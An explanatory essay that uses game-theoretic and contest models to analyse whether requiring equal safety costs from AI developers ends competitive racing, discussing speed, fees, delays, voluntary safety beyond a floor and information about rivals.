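# Whether equal safety costs remove AI developers' incentive to race

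## The equal-cost argument and what it leaves open

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety effort or performance that every developer of advanced artificial intelligence must meet. Legislators have proposed various floors for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One reason for a floor is that unsafe systems can hurt people. Another is that AI companies are in a race, a contest that rewards a developer for being ahead of its rivals and so pushes each to go faster, or take more risk, than it would alone. In such a race, a careful company may lose ground to a careless one. If a rule makes both pay for safety, the careless company loses its advantage, and the careful one no longer has a reason to imitate it.

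Politicians and AI companies both use the equal-cost argument, and it is partly right. How much a safety floor reduces racing depends on how developers compete, and they can compete in ways other than spending less on safety.

### The argument in steps

1. Making an AI system safer costs a developer money, time and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that it uses to build and run its systems).
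2. A developer that pays this cost while its rivals do not falls behind them.
3. Expecting this, each developer spends less on safety than it would like to.
4. A safety floor makes every developer pay.
5. So no developer falls behind by paying, and the pressure to cut corners goes away.

The safety cost, which some researchers call the alignment tax, takes several forms. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list data curation, testing and research into a system's social effects. They also include lost performance (a speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but less useful) and the revenue a company gives up when it declines to build something lucrative. Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, stresses compute. A developer uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and study safety,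 so compute spent on one is unavailable for the others. Developers agree that the cost is real. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough) carry significant costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Some safety work pays for itself. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that when models are unreliable, customers complain and companies hurry to fix them. The equal-cost argument concerns the other safety work, which a developer thinks is worth doing but which brings in less than the same money would elsewhere.

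The claim that a careful developer falls behind needs more support than it usually gets, because falling behind matters only if there is a first-mover advantage, a gain from arriving before rivals. Askell and her colleagues expect one because an early company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and staff. But they also note that a follower can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes about the market and wait until the regulations are clear. They grant that these advantages may outweigh the gains from being first, and they confine their analysis to cases with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Where arriving first is worth little, developers have little incentive to race, with or without a safety floor.

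Suppose being ahead in the race is worth a lot. One company cuts its safety spending to go faster, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others cut theirs to catch up. The companies end up roughly where they would have been if all of them had been careful, but with more dangerous systems.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, describes the same pattern with two firms in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes market share. A then cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. Minimum standards, Bores writes, "make sure that companies do not face competitive pressure to cut corners." Anthropic gave a similar reason for endorsing SB 53, a California law on safety disclosure, writing that without it developers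 might have a growing incentive to cut their safety programs to compete.

Both laws equalise less than the equal-cost argument requires. As Bores describes it, the RAISE Act requires companies that spend more than $100 million on training the most capable models to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose critical incidents and hold back any model they find unreasonably dangerous in their own tests. Company B could comply with a plan that includes three months of testing. By Anthropic's account, SB 53 equalises disclosure requirements, and disclosure costs less than safety. The equal-cost argument applies fully only to a law that sets the minimum amount of safety every company must provide.

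The drug industry is a better precedent. Askell and her colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on product safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept. They do not test this explanation. Even if it is right, it explains only why companies have not raced to the bottom on safety, and they still gain from getting a drug to market early.

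Gan's criticism of recent American policy is based on this difference between safety and speed. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because "each lab still gains as much from speeding up." The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so it is not a floor in the full sense. But adding penalties would not answer the objection, because a developer could pass every audit and still choose how much compute to put into building stronger models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also treats safety and speed as separate matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked for limits on the rate of progress in addition to common safety standards, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists speed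 limits separately from testing and risk assessment.

A floor can also fail in simpler ways. Companies may move to a country without one, as Askell and her colleagues warn, or comply only on paper. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a required risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. These worries are serious but apply to almost any regulation. To see whether equal costs would end the race even with a working floor, assume from here on that the floor covers every competitor and that a regulator enforces it.

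### What a developer stands to gain

Economists analyse races as games. A game, in their sense, is any situation in which what one party gets depends on the choices of others as well as its own. What a party gets is its payoff, and for an AI developer a simple version is

payoff = (p × W + B) × (1 − D) − C

Here p is the developer's chance of winning the race, and W is the prize, meaning the extra value the leader gets beyond what every developer gets. B is what the developer gets whether it wins or loses, which is zero in a winner-take-all race. D is the chance of a disaster that wipes out everybody's gains, and C is costs. Suppose W is 100, B is 50, p is 0.5, D is 0.1 and C is 10, the cost of safety work. The developer's payoff is then (0.5 × 100 + 50) × 0.9 − 10, which is 80.

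Safety work lowers D, which is its purpose, and raises C. It can also lower p, because chips and time used for safety can't be used to build a stronger model. But p depends on a developer's position relative to its rivals, so safety costs affect it only through the difference between what the developer and its rivals spend. A developer that spends 10 on safety loses ground to rivals who spend nothing, but not to rivals who also spend 10.

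The floor affects the race by closing that difference. It also raises everyone's costs and, if it works, reduces the danger for everyone, but neither effect puts one developer ahead of another.

### Two firms and one rule

Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for the prize and the other gains described above. Each can comply, spending 10 on the safety work that a floor would require, or skimp and spend nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skimps, it moves faster and wins 80 percent of the time. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if both comply, 20 percent if one skimps and 30 percent if both do. These numbers are illustrative. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

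| | B complies | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 80, 80 | 46, 104 |
| A skimps | 104, 46 | 70, 70 |

If only one developer skimps on safety, its payoff is (0.8 × 100 + 50) × 0.8 = 104, and its careful rival's payoff is (0.2 × 100 + 50) × 0.8 − 10 = 46.

Suppose there is no floor. If B complies, A gets 104 by skimping and 80 by complying. If B skimps, A gets 70 by skimping and 46 by complying. A does better by skimping in either case, and the same is true for B. So both skimp and each gets 70, though each would get 80 if both complied.

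"Both skimp" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. "Both comply" is not one, because either firm could gain 24 by skimping while the other complies. Economists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

The problem here is externalities, effects of a choice that fall on others and that the chooser therefore ignores. When A starts to skimp on safety while B complies, A gains 24 and B loses 34. Of B's loss, 27 comes from its smaller chance of the prize and 7 from the added danger of disaster. Askell and her colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its buyers. An AI disaster would also harm bystanders, and the table does not count that harm.

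Once the floor is in place, neither firm can skimp, so both comply and each gets 80. Both do better than they would without the rule, which helps explain why a company might lobby for a requirement it would not adopt alone. Microsoft, for instance, has called for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards for facial recognition. The equal-cost argument is correct in this game, where skimping is the only way to compete.

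### What the floor does not reach

Real developers have more choices than the two in the table. A floor does not directly affect how fast they work, how much safety they provide beyond the minimum, or how much the winner gets.

Speed is the easiest of these to add to the example. Suppose both firms comply with the floor, and each also decides whether to hurry by moving chips from customers to research on stronger models. Suppose too that a firm that hurries alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, that each firm that hurries adds two percentage points to the chance of disaster, and that hurrying has no other drawback. If A hurries and B does not, A's payoff rises from 80 to 86.8 and B's falls to 69.2. B then does better by hurrying too, which raises its payoff to 76. So although the floor has ended the first prisoner's dilemma, the firms are in a second one, in which both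 hurry and get 76 even though both would prefer the 80 they get when neither does.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. A testing requirement would not address that complaint, because a company that tests as much as its rivals can still lose to them if it builds more slowly.

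The example also shows what Gan calls the hazard externality, the danger that a developer adds by its speed but ignores because others bear it. When A alone hurries, the extra two points of danger add 2.2 to A's expected losses and 1.8 to B's, and A has no reason to care about B's share. A does care about its own. If hurrying added ten points of danger instead of two, A would get 78 by hurrying alone, less than the 80 it gets by not hurrying. This kind of fear is central to models in which developers hold back if their rivals do.

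Safety spending beyond the required minimum still puts a firm at a disadvantage. If the rule requires spending of 10 and one firm believes that 15 is right, every firm pays the first 10 but that firm alone pays the other 5, which lowers its chance of winning just as safety spending did before the rule. Anthropic hopes that competition can also encourage safety through a "race to the top", in which responsible practices at one company push others to match them. There is some evidence for this, but the matching can be slow. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's.

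Finally, the prize is still 100 after the floor comes in, so any permitted way of raising the chance of winning is still worth something to a firm, and slightly more than before. Ten extra points of winning chance add 7 to a firm's expected winnings when the chance of disaster is 30 percent, and 9 when the floor has cut that chance to 10 percent, because the firm is more likely to survive to enjoy the prize. The prize may also come up more than once, since Askell and her colleagues think AI development could be a perpetual race in which companies compete to stay ahead and never reach a finishing line. Companies in such a race would have a continuing reason to speed up, especially when the gap between them was small.

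## Fees, running costs and delays: how the form of the safety cost changes the race

In the two-firm example, safety work cost a flat 10 and each firm could only comply or skimp. Real developers also choose how hard to race, and a safety rule can burden them in several ways. It can impose a fee that doesn't depend on how much research a firm does, make each unit of research more expensive, or take up time. These kinds of rule affect the race differently, even when every firm bears the same cost.

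### A contest in which firms choose their effort

Economists study this kind of choice with contest models. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, defines a contest by its contenders, the actions open to them, a prize, a rule that turns actions into chances of winning, and a cost for each action. Under the most common rule, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on lobbying, a contender's chance of winning equals its own effort divided by everybody's total effort. A firm that contributes 20 of the 30 units of effort therefore has a two-in-three chance of winning.

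For an AI developer, effort means research that makes systems more capable. Set aside for now the chance of disaster and whatever both firms earn regardless of who wins. If V is the prize, x is a firm's own effort, y is its rival's effort and c is the cost of one unit of effort, then

payoff = V × x / (x + y) − c × x

An extra unit of effort adds V × y / (x + y)² to the firm's expected winnings. The firm keeps adding effort until the extra unit brings in exactly what it costs. Call the firms' unit costs c₁ and c₂. In equilibrium

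V × y = c₁ × (x + y)² and V × x = c₂ × (x + y)²

Adding the two equations and dividing by x + y gives a total effort of V / (c₁ + c₂). Firm 1's chance of winning is its share of that effort, c₂ / (c₁ + c₂).

Suppose the prize is 90. A careless firm pays 1 for each unit of research, and a careful firm pays 2 because it spends 1 on safety for every 1 it spends on research. Together they do 90 / (1 + 2) = 30 units of research, 20 by the careless firm and 10 by the careful firm. Each firm spends 20, for a total of 40. The careless firm expects to win 60 and net 40, while the careful firm expects to win 30 and net 10.

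Now a safety floor makes the careless firm pay 2 per unit of effort as well. Total effort falls to 90 / 4 = 22.5, or 11.25 per firm. Each firm spends 22.5, for a total of 45, and makes a profit of 22.5.

A regulator would like to see research fall by a quarter and safety spending rise from 10 to 22.5, as they do here. But the careful firm, which should relax according to the equal-cost argument, now does 12.5 percent more research. When it had 10 units of research and its rival had 20, one more unit was worth 2 to it, the same as the unit's cost. Once the rival has cut back to 11.25, that extra unit is worth about 2.24, so the careful firm buys more. Whatever its own cost, the careful firm does the most research when its rival's cost is the same. Counting safety spending, the two firms together now spend 45 competing for a prize of 90, up from 40.

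That comparison assumes that without a floor the careful firm would have stayed careful. The equal-cost argument assumes that it would have copied its rival. If so, both firms would pay 1 per unit and each would do 22.5 units of research, for a total of 45. Compared with that outcome, the floor halves the amount of research and leaves the firms no worse off, since each spends 22.5 and makes a profit of 22.5 either way. So a floor that adds to running costs looks much better if one believes that careful firms would otherwise have given up on safety.

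### Half the prize

The two firms spend 45 in total whether both pay 1 per unit or both pay 2. With a common unit cost c, total effort is V / 2c, so total spending is V / 2 whatever c is. If c were 5, the firms would do only 9 units of research between them and still spend 45.

A running cost that applies equally to all firms therefore slows research without reducing their incentive to win the prize. Each firm spends as much money as before but gets less research for it. For someone worried about the speed of AI development, this slowdown may be the most useful effect of a floor. But it happens because research is more expensive, and an equal cost unrelated to safety would slow research just as much.

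The reduction in effort is also easy to undo. Effort rises in proportion to the prize, so if the prize doubles from 90 to 180 while the common cost stays at 2, total effort returns to 45, the level of two careless firms competing for the smaller prize. Total spending also rises with the number of rivals. With n identical firms, it is (n − 1) / n of the prize, so for a prize of 90, three firms spend 60 in total and ten spend 81.

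### Fees that do not grow with research

Some safety requirements cost roughly the same however much research a firm does. Writing and publishing a safety plan is one example, and most of the disclosure that California's SB 53 requires is probably another. Suppose each firm pays a fixed fee, F, to take part. The fee doesn't change what a firm gains from one more unit of research, so neither firm changes its effort. If two firms each pay 2 per unit of research, each does 11.25 units with or without a fee of 10, but the fee lowers each firm's profit from 22.5 to 12.5.

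This holds until the fee is large enough to drive a firm out. Before the fee, each of two equal firms makes a profit of a quarter of the prize. If F is greater than V / 4, which is 22.5 here, the firms cannot both stay in and break even, so one leaves. The other then wins with hardly any effort, and with a fee of 30 it keeps about 60. Such a fee ends the race by leaving one company in control of the technology.

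An equal fee can do worse than that if the firms' other costs still differ. In the earlier example, the careless firm pays 1 and makes a profit of 40, while the careful firm pays 2 and makes a profit of 10. If both had to pay a fee of 15, the careful firm would lose 5. It could leave the race, or it could stop its extra safety work and make 22.5 before the fee and 7.5 after it. An equal fee could therefore drive out the only firm that was voluntarily paying for safety, or lead it to stop doing so.

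### Delays

A safety rule can also delay firms. Suppose firm A needs 10 months to build its next system and firm B needs 12, and a new rule adds three months of testing to each. They now finish after 13 and 15 months, so A still leads by two months. If finishing a month earlier would have given B an extra payoff of 5 before the rule, it still does, so B has the same incentive to hurry through the first 12 months.

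The delay does have some effects. Everyone else gets three more months to prepare. A prize that arrives later is also worth a little less today: if firms discount the future at 1 percent a month, three months take about 3 percent off the prize, and effort in the contest model falls by about 3 percent with it. The delay also stops the competition over testing time that Bores described, because neither firm may now go below the minimum. Nothing in it stops them from competing over the months before testing begins. (A compulsory wait between finishing a system and releasing it raises a further issue, since firms may use the wait to work on the next one.)

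A rule that slows all work by the same proportion can strengthen the incentive to hurry. Suppose monitoring requirements make every stage of development take 50% longer. A and B now need 15 and 18 months instead of 10 and 12, so A's lead grows from two months to three. Any shortcut that used to save a month now saves a month and a half.

### When a closer contest makes firms try harder

Contest organisers usually want more effort, and one way to get it is to make the contenders more equal. Chowdhury, Esteve‐González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, survey policies that do this. Organisers adopt them because unequal ability often leads to low effort. A weak contender sees little point in trying, so a strong one can ease off. A safety regulator wants less effort from AI developers, at least on speed, so it can use this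 literature to identify policies that might make the race faster.

Much of it concerns the all-pay auction, in which every contender pays for its effort, as in Tullock's lottery, but the one with the most effort is certain to win. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) applied this model to lobbyists competing for a political favour, and found that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible may do best to exclude the lobbyists who value the favour most. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) explains that this is because the remaining lobbyists may compete more intensely once a far stronger one has gone. If three lobbyists value a favour at 100, 40 and 36, the first two bid and pay a total of 28 on average, while the third stays out. If the politician excludes the first, the other two pay a total of 34.2 on average.

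The same formulas apply to careless and careful firms. A firm that pays 2 per unit of effort for a prize of 90 behaves like a firm that pays 1 for a prize of 45. In the all-pay version, each firm has to vary its effort unpredictably, because a rival that knew the amount could win with slightly more, so the efforts below are averages. The table shows total research effort under each kind of contest.

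| | Chance of winning proportional to effort | Greater effort always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Careless firm pays 1, careful firm pays 2 | 30 | 33.75 |
| Both pay 2 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Both pay 1 | 45 | 90 |

When the firm that does more research always wins, a floor that raises the careless firm's costs to the careful firm's level increases average total research by a third. Without the floor, the careful firm does no research half the time and averages 11.25. With the floor, it always competes and its average doubles to 22.5. The careless firm averages 22.5 in both cases, because the effects of its higher research cost and stronger rival cancel out. With the floor, the two firms together spend the entire prize on average, so neither expects a profit.

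The effect of a floor on speed depends on how reliably effort decides the winner and on what the careful firm would have done without it. If the careful firm would have become careless, the floor halves research in both the lottery and the all-pay auction. If it would have stayed careful, the floor slows research in the lottery and speeds it up in the all-pay auction. Thomas and Wang (2017), in *Marginal Subsidies in Tullock Contests*, found a similar dependence. To get the most total effort from a limited budget, a contest organiser should subsidise the weaker contender if effort decides the winner accurately enough, and the stronger one if it doesn't.

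AI development probably falls between the lottery and the all-pay contest. A developer can outspend its rivals and still lose to one with a better idea, as in the lottery, but developers with more compute tend to build stronger systems. The all-pay result is more a warning about what could happen than a forecast.

Capping what each competitor may spend can also raise total spending, as Che and Gale showed for lobbyists in *Caps on Political Lobbying*. Without a cap, the lobbyist who values the prize more can deter the other by threatening to outspend it. A cap removes that threat, so the weaker lobbyist competes harder. In the example above, if a regulator limited each firm to 20 units of research, both would go up to the limit, for a total of 40, compared with 33.75 without it. A limit of 15 would bring the total down to 30. Che and Gale suggest that limits on each firm's research spending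 could shorten the expected time to an innovation. A cap meant to slow AI development might therefore speed up the leader and its rivals unless it is tight.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these paradoxes. Fang's *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (2002) proved that neither the exclusion result nor the cap result holds in Tullock's lottery. Fehr and Schmid's *Exclusion in the All-Pay Auction* found in laboratory experiments that excluding the most able bidder was not profitable, even where the theory predicted that it would be.

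The cap result also depends on a cap that nobody can exceed. Kaplan and Wettstein's *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* points out that contenders can get around real caps. The University of Oregon, for example, kept to strict rules on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. If contenders can exceed a cap at some extra cost, the cap always lowers their bids, but their total spending, including fines and less efficient substitutes, stays the same. In Kaplan and Wettstein's model, expected spending depends only on how much the contenders value the prize, whatever cost schedule they share. This is the all-pay counterpart of the half-the-prize result, and it holds even when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

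The speed of the race also depends on how a government equalises costs. A floor raises the careless firm's costs, whereas a subsidy for the careful firm's safety work would lower the careful firm's. In the lottery, a subsidy that cut the careful firm's unit cost from 2 to 1 would raise its research from 10 units to 22.5 and total research from 30 to 45. The safety work would still happen, but the race would be 50% faster.

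### Money and time in the same race

Contest models of this kind combine money and time into one number, the cost of effort. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race in which the two are separate. Two teams race through W rounds towards a prize B, and in each round a team plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the team at speed 1, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it at speed s > 1. Each round also brings in a small market benefit b, which the teams share according to speed, but an unsafe team may get caught and lose its share for that round. A team that always plays UNSAFE has probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

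In one of their settings, B is 10,000, W is 100, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5, p is 60 percent and an unsafe team gets caught half the time. Their formulas give these payoffs per round, with the row team's payoff in each cell.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays SAFE | 51 | 1.8 |
| Team plays UNSAFE | 60.5 | 30.6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which two safe teams get 51 each and two unsafe teams only 30.6.

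If the unsafe team also pays the safe team's cost of 1 per round but keeps its speed advantage, the bottom row becomes 60.1 and 30.2. The dilemma remains, because the safety cost is small next to a prize worth 100 per round. If the unsafe team instead loses its speed advantage (s = 1), a safe team and an unsafe one reach the goal together and share the prize. The unsafe team then gets about 20 against either rival and the safe team gets more than 50, so the dilemma disappears.

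Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for p that hold when the prize dominates, meaning that B / W is much larger than b. In that case b and c drop out of the comparison. Two safe teams each get half of B / W per round. Two unsafe teams finish s times sooner, so each gets s times as much per round, provided that disaster does not strike. The safe teams do better when 1 is greater than s × (1 − p), which means

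p > 1 − 1/s

The other threshold tells us which behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues imagine a population of teams that meet in pairs, tend to copy whoever earns more, and sometimes make mistakes. They call safe behaviour favoured if one safe team is more likely to take over an unsafe population than the other way round. In a large population this comes down to asking which behaviour earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half of it against another unsafe one, in both cases s times sooner and with probability 1 − p. Safe behaviour comes out ahead only when

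p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skimping on safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. Between them, all the teams would be better off if they all behaved safely, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and say that regulation is needed there. With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team that wins. The lower threshold does not change.

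Neither formula contains c, so a rule that equalised the money cost of safety but left the unsafe team its extra speed would move neither threshold. Shrinking the speed gain also does little to help unless it falls to zero. At s = 1.1 the thresholds are 9 percent and 70 percent, so the dilemma zone is wider than at s = 1.5. Even a slightly faster team wins the whole prize, so the model is closer to the all-pay auction than to the lottery. At exactly s = 1 the teams tie and the formulas no longer apply. If the prize dominates, any chance of disaster then makes safety the better choice both for the group and for each team.

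The model's conclusion about low risks leaves out harm to people outside the race. Han and colleagues say that below the lower threshold, unsafe development is the better outcome and regulation could do harm, but they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the teams. A 30 percent chance of disaster may be a reasonable bet for a company that can lose only its own gains and still be a terrible one for the people who live with the result. They did extend the model to disasters that also hurt the rival team. When the prize dominates, this leaves the thresholds unchanged, because a safe team that has lost the race has little left to lose. Adding the losses of bystanders, which they did not do, would lower the level of risk at which safety is better for everyone and so widen the dilemma zone.

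The money cost does matter when the prize is far away. If W is very large, teams earn mostly from the benefit of each round, and B has little effect. Suppose b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and nobody gets caught. In a comparison of teams that are always safe with teams that are always unsafe, safe behaviour spreads if p is above 64 percent. If the unsafe teams also had to pay 1 per round, the threshold would be 33 percent. The equal-cost argument is therefore stronger in an ordinary market, where companies earn steadily from what they sell, than in a race for one enormous prize.

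Who competes with whom also matters. The original model lets any team meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the teams on networks. When every team had the same small number of neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few teams had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became rarer for almost every combination of speed and risk. They conclude that less regulation is needed when connections are this uneven and that a regulator could concentrate on a minority of influential firms.

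In practice, the effect of a safety floor on the race depends on whether each requirement costs money or slows development. A rich company will hardly notice the cost of an outside auditor, so requiring every company to hire one does little to change the race. Using a fifth of its chips to monitor systems in training does slow a company down, at least while chips are scarce, and a company that skips the monitoring moves ahead. Requiring every company to do the monitoring removes that advantage. In the model of Han and colleagues, it also removes the incentive to race, because skipping safety is the only way to go faster. They conclude that when the prize is near, "controlling the development speed of AI teams appears essential", though they want policymakers to check first that the race is in the dilemma zone.

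## Whether developers go beyond the required minimum

In the models so far, a firm either met the safety standard or ignored it. Real developers can also exceed it. Whether they would is important because a legislature may set the standard lower than even the companies think is right.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each developer chooses how safe to be, and many later models build on it. The model has no required minimum level of safety, but one is easy to add. Adding a minimum makes the race safer, though evenly matched developers do only what it requires. With full information, only a developer that is ahead does more.

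### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety level 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety level 0.2, which scores 0.5.

The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In this example the chance of disaster is 80 percent, because it depends only on the winner's safety level.

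A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, as in a winner-take-all race, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead by a capability lead of D (a letter that earlier stood for the chance of disaster). The laggard can win only if its safety level is more than D below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the laggard can win by going just below s − D, which gives it a payoff of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. It prefers to lose when

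(1 − e) × s ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D / e

The highest safety level the leader can keep is therefore D / e, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4. If the leader tried 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.3 from losing. Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams taking turns to cut safety a little until neither wants to cut further. Here they stop when the leader is at 0.4, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

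The leading team's precautions depend on its lead over its rival, not on how capable it is. A highly capable team with an equally capable rival has a lead of 0, so it takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

D / e is not the only equilibrium. If the laggard takes no precautions, the leader can't go above 0.2 without losing, and the laggard can't gain by changing its choice, so 0.2 is also an equilibrium. Every safety level for the leader between D and D / e, here 0.2 and 0.4, can be an equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues pick the safest one without discussing the others. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) justify this choice in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding luck to the model, so that a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. With luck there is only one equilibrium. As luck becomes unimportant, the leader's safety level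 approaches D / e and the laggard's approaches (1 − e) × D / e, which is 0.2 in the example.

### Adding a floor

The calculation that follows is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper. Suppose that neither team may choose a safety level below f. As before, the laggard doesn't want to undercut a leader whose safety level is D / e or less. It also can't undercut a leader at f + D or less, because it would have to go below the floor. So the leader can afford

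the larger of D / e and f + D, up to 1

This table shows the safety levels that teams choose when enmity is 0.5.

| Floor | Leader with a lead of 0.2 | Its laggard | Two level rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A required minimum of 0.1 doesn't affect the unequal teams, because the laggard already chooses 0.2, though it does rule out the worst of the other equilibria, in which the leader chooses between 0.2 and 0.3. A minimum of 0.3 forces the laggard to be safer, and the leader can then be safer without losing.

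The floor's whole effect comes from restraining the laggard. The leader was already above 0.3, so a floor of 0.3 that applied only to the leader would change nothing. This is a problem for laws that cover only the biggest spenders, as the RAISE Act does. If a smaller rival is close behind and exempt, the leader has as much reason to skimp on safety as before.

The leader still provides more safety than the law requires, but less of it is voluntary. Without a legal minimum, it voluntarily provides a safety level of 0.4. With a minimum of 0.3, it provides 0.5, of which only 0.2 is voluntary. Once the minimum is high enough to force the laggard to provide more safety than it otherwise would, the leader exceeds the minimum by exactly the size of its lead, regardless of the level of enmity.

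In this model, the equal-cost argument is only partly right. The safety floor limits the race, because developers can gain ground only by cutting safety and the floor limits how far they can cut. But they are still under pressure to cut safety down to the minimum. Two evenly matched developers at a floor of 0.3 each expect a payoff of 0.225, whereas each would expect 0.75 if both chose total safety. They can't reach that outcome on their own, because either could win for certain by being slightly less safe than the other. A regulator that wants evenly matched developers to reach a safety level of 0.8 therefore has to require 0.8.

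Adding competitors makes voluntary safety rarer, since the leader has to worry about its closest rival. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the next best by 0.33 on average when there are two teams and by 0.17 when there are five. With five teams, a leader facing a binding minimum exceeds it by about half as much as it would with two.

Other sources give some support to the idea that safety beyond the minimum depends on a lead. Anthropic's safety policy makes pausing depend on a significant lead, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players took more risks when they trailed. But a bigger lead doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or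 the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising this line of work, report that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may gamble, which is dangerous in a model where it has some chance of winning.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding is that information can make the race more dangerous. They compare races in which teams know everyone's capabilities, as assumed above, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. They argue that the last condition was close to the real situation at the time, since AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

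Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, the race is safer because differences in capability matter more than skimping on safety. With n teams and an enmity of e, a team that knows nothing chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), while a team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses c / (e × n − e + 1). Both levels are capped at 1. For an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

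| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is nearly tied with a rival knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Without any information about capabilities, a team can't tell whether a cut would make a difference. Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they are weak, so the danger arises when every team happens to be weak.

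Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, as in the table. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In the original model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities, but knowing everyone's capability isn't always more dangerous than knowing only one's own. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own have a 67 percent chance of disaster, compared with 78 percent for two teams that know only their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the case for openness is stronger when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In one of their simulations, sharing this information increases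 the risk only when a team with a score lead of 0.1 wins more than about 65 percent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a false belief about being behind can drive a race, but it is a weak test of the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate it.

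### A floor when teams know less

A floor can be added to the other two conditions in the same way, again going beyond the original paper. If teams know nothing, they all choose the same safety level, because no team can tell whether it has a lead that would let it be safer. A floor below that level has no effect, and a floor above it puts every team exactly at the floor.

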